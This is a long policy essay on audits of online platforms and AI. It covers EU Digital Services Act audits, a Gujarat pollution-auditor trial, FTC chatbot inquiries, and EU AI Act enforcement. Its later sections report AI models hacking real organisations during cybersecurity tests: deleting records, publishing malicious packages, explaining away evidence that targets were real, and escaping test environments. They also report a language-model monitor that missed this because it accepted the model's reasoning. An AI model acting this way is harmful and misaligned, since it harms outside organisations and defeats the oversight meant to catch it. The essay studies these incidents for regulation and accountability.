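The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its misleading "verified" badges, its archive of advertisements and its obstacles to researchers. BDO had declined to judge X's compliance on all three. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million. According to KPMG, Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025, although the Act required one.

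The AliExpress case is the most informative because it concerned the risk assessment itself. The European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the marketplace did not diligently assess or effectively reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no opinion on whether AliExpress met these duties. Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026) reports that AliExpress, which later changed auditors, called the decision disproportionate.

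KPMG had given no opinion, so the fine did not contradict it. But the fine does weaken the argument that the risk duties are too vague to audit, because an auditor with access to staffing records could examine whether a company has enough reviewers for its workload. The Commission did have far longer to investigate than KPMG, and took more than a year to get from its preliminary findings to the fine.

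Researchers have found other weaknesses in the audits:

- Albert reports that auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented a process. At least three first-round auditors told their clients to clarify when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. They did not decide whether any particular feature should have had one.
- DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked the labelling of paid posts by influencers on eight platforms. All eight passed, though the auditors understood the rule differently and varied in rigour.
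- Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined 19 audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the data that platforms publish about themselves.

National regulators might have corrected this, but they have also relied on the companies' accounts. In 2025, their joint board published an overview of the main systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the board needs to examine the companies' reports more critically and use more independent research.

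### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

X appears to have changed auditors to punish the previous one for bad news, but it might have had other reasons. Some EU rules on financial audits require companies to change auditors regularly. A single case is also not enough to establish how payment affects what auditors report.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. As under the DSA, each plant chose and paid its auditor.

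The researchers worked with the regulator for two years. Out of 473 plants, they randomly selected about half for a new system with several changes:

- The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

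The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly only under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

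The trial shows that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect what they report. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them all together. Random assignment without the repeated measurements, for example, might have had much less effect.

The Gujarat results apply only partly to audits under the DSA. These auditors do not call nearly every client compliant, as auditors did under the old Gujarat system. The large accounting firms also have international reputations to protect, and their reports are public. But those pressures are weakest for the risk duties, where a lenient conclusion is hard to prove wrong because nobody can remeasure "systemic risk" as they can a chimney's smoke.

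The Gujarat system would be easiest to copy for the measurable duties. The Commission could assign auditors from an approved list and have someone else re-examine a random sample of the 200 decisions in the earlier example. It already charges very large platforms a yearly supervision fee, so it could presumably collect the cost of audits the same way.

In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom commission a "skilled person's report", which *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes as a way to investigate a possible breach or understand a service's risks. Ofcom appoints or approves the expert, and the company pays. Under this arrangement, X could not have replaced FTI with an auditor it preferred without Ofcom's approval.

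### The charge of audit-washing

Critics use "audit-washing" to describe audits that make a company look accountable without testing what matters. Goodman and Tréhu (2022) warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that poorly defined audits of algorithms could do this. Albert criticizes the DSA on similar grounds because he thinks checklists of documents and internal controls can displace the question of whether a platform is harming people. Scott and Jahangir also note that the published reports do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

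The auditors have a reasonable defence. They gave most of their clients a negative overall opinion, which would be of little use to those clients as publicity. BDO states that only X and the regulators should use its report. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on risk partly to the broad wording of the law and thinks auditors need more guidance. An auditor who invented a strict standard for "effective" protection of elections would be making policy without authority.

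This defence is more convincing for the vague duties than for the refusals to judge. FTI found that X had failed to produce an assessment it claimed to have, and that finding did not depend on a theory of democracy. Auditors could report such findings during an investigation and state that the Commission may know more. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act allows auditors to withhold opinions because of an investigation. The Commission had not formally addressed the issue when Albert wrote, but it could settle much of it by publishing a clear rule.

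### Inquiries that begin with reported harm

A regulator can also start from a harm that people have already reported and demand an explanation from the company. The company then has less control over what is examined, and it cannot choose the examiner.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. Parents had sued Character.AI and OpenAI after teenagers who had confided in their chatbots died by suicide. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and how they make money from keeping users engaged.

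These questions are more specific than most of what DSA auditors ask, and companies are legally required to answer them. But the FTC asked them under its power to study an industry, which does not involve accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

Companies moved faster than that. Later in September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and in October Character.AI announced it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits and bad publicity probably prompted these changes at least as much as the FTC's orders did.

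Regulators responded more quickly to Grok's images. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both investigations examined whether X had assessed the risks before it changed its service. Within days of Ofcom's announcement, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. As with the Italian ban on ChatGPT, early pressure seems to have changed the product long before any final decision. The Commission's investigation was still open at the start of December.

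The British case also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom could investigate X because people shared the images there, but it said in February that the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots prevented it from investigating how the separate Grok app created illegal images. Whether the investigation could cover the model therefore depended on where someone used it.

Inquiries like these depend on someone noticing the harm. Grok posted its images in public, where journalists and campaigners could find and count them. When a chatbot encourages a lonely person's delusions in private, outsiders may learn of it only if a family finds the conversation. A yearly risk assessment should be better at finding such harms early, because the company can study its own records before anyone sues.

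So far, companies seem to add these risks after the public has heard of them. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessments include new risks about people who turn to AI with thoughts of suicide and about unhealthy relationships with chatbots. By then, the FTC had been asking Google's parent company about its chatbots for more than a year.

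## What these audits do not examine in powerful models

In the first seven months of 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the computer systems of several real organisations during the company's tests. These models were among the most capable in existence, but most of the audits described so far would not have examined anything related to the break-ins.

### Four incidents during safety tests

Developers test how well their models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another computer on a closed network. In exercises built by the company Irregular, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models also ran without the filters that block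 hacking in Anthropic's released products, since the aim was to measure what they could do.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for similar incidents and found three. It found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

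- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
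- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised this in a longer assessment on 9 September, attributing the incidents to two tendencies in the models as well as the open connection. The models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task. For example, researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, then restarted the model from that point. It kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped on its own, but the model mostly carried on when researchers reran it.

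All this comes from Anthropic, the company responsible, which has an interest in how the events are described. The assessment does contain admissions that make the company look worse, including that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of behaviour this bad. An outside check is most needed for its claims that the models had no goals beyond their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they did.

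### Which audits would have looked

| Audit | Would it have examined anything relevant? |
|---|---|
| Training-data summaries | Hardly. They describe the data, not the behaviour that the developer rewarded |
| China's test before release | A little. It tests the model itself, but only its answers to questions |
| Data protection inspection | Partly. It could cover the user data that Opus 4.7 took |
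| New York bias audit | No |
| Paired test for bias | No, although its method would have helped |
| DSA audit | No. Anthropic runs no designated platform or search engine |
| Inquiry into reported harm | Yes, but only once someone had reported it |

The Chinese test comes closest in design, but a model could pass it with a perfect score and still behave recklessly when it has a computer to operate and a day to work. (Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.)

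A data protection authority would have had good reason to ask about the user data, but it normally learns of a breach from the organisation that lost the data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. An inquiry like those into Grok's images would have had the same problem, because nobody outside Anthropic knew about the intrusions and so nobody had complained.

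DSA audits are no better suited to OpenAI's case, even though ChatGPT is now a designated search engine. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, which an auditor of ChatGPT's search function would have had no reason to examine.

The method behind paired tests proved useful to Anthropic's researchers, who did much the same thing when they edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran the model.

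These mismatches arise because the existing audits differ from an audit of a powerful model in what they examine, which property they check, when they take place, what access the auditor has and what happens after a bad result.

### Object and property

Most of these audits examine either a product that a company built with a model, such as a hiring tool, or a document it wrote about the model, such as a risk assessment. That makes sense when the concern is unfair hiring or illegal posts. But these audits do not show how the same model behaves in other settings, such as when it acts as an agent that can use the internet and run programs.

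The audits also check different properties. Bias audits are about fairness. Training-data summaries and privacy inspections are largely about provenance, meaning where the data came from and whether the company was allowed to use it. For a frontier model, an auditor would need to ask about at least three more:

- **Capability:** what the model can do if it tries, such as breaking into a company's network.
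- **Conduct:** what it actually does when it has the opportunity.
- **Security:** whether the company can keep the model contained, and keep other people from stealing it.

Anthropic's exercises were meant to measure capability, so the models' capability was no surprise. The harm involved failures of both security and model conduct. A properly sealed network would have prevented it however the models behaved, and a more cautious model would have stopped when it encountered signs that its target was real.

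Testing a model's capabilities is a poor substitute for testing how it behaves. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 31% for Opus 5. It seems unlikely that Mythos 5.1 behaved better because it was worse at hacking. Anthropic warns that the software running the simulation was set up to actively provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The comparison between models is more informative than the percentages, though Anthropic also has reservations about the exact ranking.

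### Timing

Most of these audits cover tools and services that are already in use or about to be. The company that trains a frontier model may use it to write code and run experiments long before then. Anthropic's research model was internal, and the version of Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems was an early one. All four incidents happened in the kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so even a perfect audit on release day would have come too late to prevent them.

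Safety testing is therefore a risky use of a model. Anthropic now argues that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in, a standard it did not meet in this case.

The January incident also went undiscovered until August, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity. Software flagged 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them, finding the four known incidents and no others as serious.

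British MPs have started to treat this period before release as a gap in the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework, including insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release, and no compulsory incident reporting. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

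### Access

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets them see. Cen and Alur compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture and the trained model. The table adds internal records, which were essential in the 2026 investigations.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: send inputs, see outputs | How this model responds to the inputs tried | How it responds to others; why; what the developer intended |
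| Weights | The same, plus what happens inside the model as it responds | What the developer knew and decided |
| Architecture without weights | What the model takes in and puts out; how its parts connect | How the trained model behaves |
| Training data | Where the data came from; obvious gaps in it | How the trained model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developer rewarded; which checks it ran | How the trained model behaves |
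| Internal records and staff | What the model has done; what the company knew and decided | How the model will behave in new situations |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Two models with the same architecture and training data can behave quite differently, because the result also depends on many choices made during training. An auditor who sees only the ingredients therefore can't say with confidence what the finished model does, while one who queries the model gets evidence about that particular model. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. (There are levels in between, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers.)

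Black-box access also reveals few trade secrets, and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur doubt that auditors often need access to the entire training pipeline, since an audit that must suit many systems cannot be tailored to each one. This argument is good when applied to New York's hiring tools but weaker for frontier models, because the few leading developers could each have their own audit.

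Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice, but models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A tester also has to think of the right situation to test. Anthropic had every kind of access to its own models but still missed the problem before release, because it had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Outside testers with black-box access would also have had to think of such an exercise.

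Deeper access helped a great deal once Anthropic knew what to look for. With the weights, its researchers could study the model's internal activity, where they found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements did not always match its internal state. They learned more from the training procedure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task, and another version without them. It chose the version without the exercises, which staff found much more usable, though safety tests rated it slightly worse, by an amount within the usual variation. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's bad conduct.

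An auditor could not have discovered that decision by querying the released model. Cen and Alur give an older example from Facebook. Around 2017, the company ranked posts by a formula that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This amplified emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula early could at least have asked the company to justify it.

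An auditor could have found the break-ins themselves only in internal records, and even there they would not have been easy to find. The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. An auditor who read a random sample of 4,000 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs.

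Auditors therefore need software to do most of the reading, and software can be fooled. Anthropic checked whether one of its language-model-based monitoring systems would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers showed it the actions and their results without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

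### What outside investigators got in practice

Two reviews by METR show how much an outside reviewer can learn when a company cooperates. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. METR's original review, which it later updated, found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is more useful than what most DSA auditors have concluded about risk assessments, because it addresses whether the company's argument is sound and not just whether the company wrote one.

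The other review concerned OpenAI's incident, in which roughly 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could read about 1,300 complete records of what the agents did and wrote. METR accepted no fee, only free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

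OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the basic terms of the arrangement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

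The investigators had planned to stay for two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a fuller dataset. The first dataset evidently had gaps, and OpenAI could choose whether to fill them. Even with the fuller dataset, the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

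METR writes with unusual frankness that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that while drafting and editing it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions. Because METR doesn't charge a fee, it avoids the financial pressure on a DSA auditor, whom the audited company pays, but it still depends on companies for access.

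Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for the four Claude incidents. METR gets at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with staff who may share confidential information. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation also requires running the models involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, investigators could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. That goes far beyond black-box access. It would be expensive and expose the company's most valuable secrets, so working on its premises makes sense as a compromise.

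### Consequence

A New York employer can keep using a hiring tool after publishing a very poor impact ratio. A DSA auditor's negative opinion leads to a written reply and may, much later, lead to a fine. Some authorities can do more. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT's use of Italians' data within days, and Chinese officials can delay a release. But those powers exist to protect personal data and control content, and officials have rarely used them to stop a model because of what it can do.

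In July, Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble. Regulators in the United Kingdom could have done little to stop a company that preferred to continue. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, issued *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) alongside its September report. The document states that British laws apply to AI mainly once someone deploys it. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block a release they consider too dangerous.

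Computer Weekly reports that Ofcom, the ICO and the equality regulator told the committee they deal only with particular uses of AI. None of them can approve or refuse a new AI product.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, has the right expertise. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities in them. But it cannot compel developers to hand over a model, so it relies on their goodwill. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, nothing guarantees any action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

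A regulator's power to stop a model is also much weaker once the company has published the model's weights. The regulator can order the company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the model.

### Should regulators govern models or their uses?

One response is that the audits already examine the right thing. The UK government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). The government had written to 19 existing regulators in January to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* quotes Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who explained the approach as leaving AI to "regulators who understand their sectors".

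There are good reasons for this. A model harms nobody until someone runs it, and people can use the same model to write a job advert or attack a network. Even its biases depend on the task and the prompt, as the hiring experiments showed. A medicines regulator knows what error rate is tolerable in a diagnosis, but a general AI regulator would have to learn this for every field at once. Tests of models are also immature. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem, so a law that set a pass mark now might make a bad test the legal standard.

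Supporters of this approach also have an answer to the Anthropic incidents. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, gave part of it the day after the July disclosure. His *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the incidents at both companies as containment failures, to which decades-old security principles still apply. Anthropic accepts that none of its incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. One could add that a hacking exercise is a use of a model, so the law could hold the company running it responsible, as it would any other user.

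Anthropic's product safeguards also support this view. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth. A compulsory test before release might well have missed the behaviour, since Anthropic's own tests did.

This answer is convincing about containment but less convincing about who would enforce it. Britain divides AI regulation by sector, and a developer's private test of an unreleased model does not obviously fall under any one regulator. The health, finance and broadcasting regulators would each have had good reason to think another regulator was responsible.

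A model can also show the same behaviour across different uses. In simulated programming and data tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, compared with 0% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic considers behaviour like that in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use. But if a model has such a flaw, its developer can reduce it once through training, whereas rules that apply at the point of use would make every business using the model guard against it separately.

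The Joint Committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), similarly objects that developers can pass legal liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to spot a risk. An employer renting a closed model is an example.

During the committee's hearings, Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. The comparison partly supports the other side, because regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of approved uses. But regulators also check medicines for side effects that could harm any patient, whatever their condition, and recklessness in a model is rather like such a side effect.

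The two positions are closer than they sound. The government's statement covers "most" AI systems, which leaves room to treat a few very powerful ones differently. Ritchie accepts that regulating uses works well for some issues, but also wants safety requirements for models. Because the tests are immature, there is good reason not to set a numerical pass mark yet, but much less reason to let developers decide who may inspect a model or whether to report that it has broken into someone's computer.

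### Does extreme risk draw attention from present harm?

Some people who want more regulation raise another objection. In evidence to MPs and peers published by the UK Parliament, one witness criticised the government's promised AI bill because officials had described it as about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to do much about the effects of systems already in use, such as ChatGPT. On this view, the time ministers spend on hypothetical catastrophes leaves them less time to deal with biased hiring software or fake sexual images.

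The worry is reasonable, because legislative time and technical staff are scarce. New York's experience shows what happens when little effort goes into enforcing a law about present harm. The Joint Committee also found that the UK government had taken important steps on some risks, "especially around national security", while protection against discrimination and loss of privacy remained patchy. However, the committee describes economic growth as the government's main focus, so the focus on growth may have displaced more work on present harm than attention to extreme risk did.

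A law can also address both kinds of harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, describes the bill that the Joint Committee wants. It would require organisations to tell people when AI significantly affects them and would ban software that infers people's emotions. It would also prohibit very powerful systems that could cause widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control. The government promised legislation on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had still not introduced a bill more than two years later, so in Britain neglecting either kind of harm has not done much to address the other.

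The Anthropic incidents also make it harder to separate present harms from future risks. In 2026, Opus 4.7 harmed a company by copying and deleting its user records, even though a model that ignores signs that it is doing real damage sounds like a future problem. The company's customers would have had an ordinary privacy complaint if they had known whom to complain about.

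## Laws that reach powerful models directly

Some laws apply to the developers of powerful models regardless of how the models are used. The EU has the broadest powers, and several American states passed laws in 2025 and 2026. These laws come much closer to covering the Anthropic break-ins than bias audits or platform audits do. But lawyers disagree about whether the EU's law covers a developer's private tests, and under most of the state laws no auditor goes into the company.

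### What the AI Act demands of the largest models

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in this law means large-scale harm from a very capable model. The DSA uses the same term for the risks of large platforms. The Commission's examples in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

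The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days.

The developer of such a model has four extra duties under Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

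- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from developing, selling or using it
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack

These duties cover capability, conduct and security, which the other audits mostly ignore. However, the duties do not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable.

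The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills in some of the detail. It is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show another adequate way of complying. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign any of it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies that don't sign can expect more questions from the Commission.

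Under the code, a developer writes a framework that sets out which risks it will accept, tests each model against it, and sends the AI Office a report on the model. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer searched and found nobody qualified.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. For example, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting only when it learns that its model was involved. Anthropic disclosed three of its break-ins in July but did not discover the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

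The code also requires developers to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This would help an inspector, who could ask Anthropic, for example, who approved training Mythos 5 without the exercises that rewarded it for accepting defeat, and who was supposed to question that choice.

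### Documents, evaluations and orders

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its powers escalate, beginning with information.

Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, test results and other records. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

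Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. It can do this when it cannot tell from the documents whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel, a group of outside experts who mostly work in academia. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

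The Act mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. The European Commission's detailed rules, adopted in July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further. Evaluators may get access to the weights and the servers that run the model, along with every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. They may inspect and change the system's state during an interaction, which is roughly what Anthropic's researchers did when they edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

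The developer does not choose these experts. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but awkward, because the people who know most about testing frontier models often learned it by working with the developers. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert.

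Finally, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure:

- (a) steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties of all general-purpose developers
- (b) steps to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk
- (c) restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item does not mention Article 55, so the Commission must evaluate a model before it can order the developer to fix a systemic risk under (b). Documents alone may be enough for a fine, but such an order depends on the office being able to carry out a serious evaluation.

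Christoph also describes a gentler route, in which a developer can offer commitments during talks and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. EU competition cases often end this way.

The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act. British regulators have no comparable power.

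The maximum fine is the same as for training-data summaries. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion. Before fining a company, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the August 2027 deadline for older models generally applies to these duties too. This delay matters less as companies replace those models.

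### Who does the work, and what they have done

In June 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to Fortune (2026), the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 new hires worked on safety, the total would be 78, about half of the 160 staff that the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

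In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) explains that the Commission plans to make up for this with its scientific panel and specialised safety firms. He adds that public authorities have to compete with private companies for AI experts.

The office is too small to examine everything, and people disagree about what it should prioritize. Laura Lazaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend its enforcement resources "solely" on hacking and loss of control, and should also ask whether developers have considered fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the office to avoid "niche concerns" and follow the priorities of the officials who regulate platforms. By October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of its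 enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The EU also faces pressure from the US government. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Most of the companies that Article 55 affects are American.

So far the office has mainly asked questions. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, according to Wilson Sonsini. Its August requests covered cybersecurity as well as safety and copyright, Euractiv reports.

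The new powers should at least save time. Before August, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed to share it only in June. The AI Office could now set a deadline for complying with such a request and fine a company that missed it.

### Does the Act cover a developer's own tests?

The first serious test of these powers concerns the break-ins. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to both companies. The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the office had asked leading developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the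 use of their models. One question was whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Officials want more detail about the break-ins and whether they affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

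The companies have a good legal argument. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, both in its definition of a general-purpose model (Article 3(63)) and in its scope (Article 2(8)). The European Commission itself tells the public that such activities "are not subject to this regulation". Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the tests in which the models escaped.

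The Commission has several possible replies.

1. Article 55 makes developers assess risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That word would mean very little if the Act ignored everything before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.
2. The research exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Anthropic's models were on the real internet, whatever the company believed. This is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and Anthropic's connection was an accident.
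3. A company can start using a model internally without selling it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model generally counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. This could cover a model that writes the company's code every day. It is harder to apply to one that is only sitting a test.
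4. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The company may have done so out of caution, and a notification does not decide what the law means, but it would be slightly awkward to argue afterwards that the Act had nothing to do with the matter.

The first argument seems strongest for a model that later reached the market. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after an early version had broken into outside systems. From the day of release, the company had to give the EU an assessment of the model's risks, including those from its development, and officials can ask why the assessment missed something so serious. This avoids much of the problem with the exemption, because officials would be judging the assessment rather than the test.

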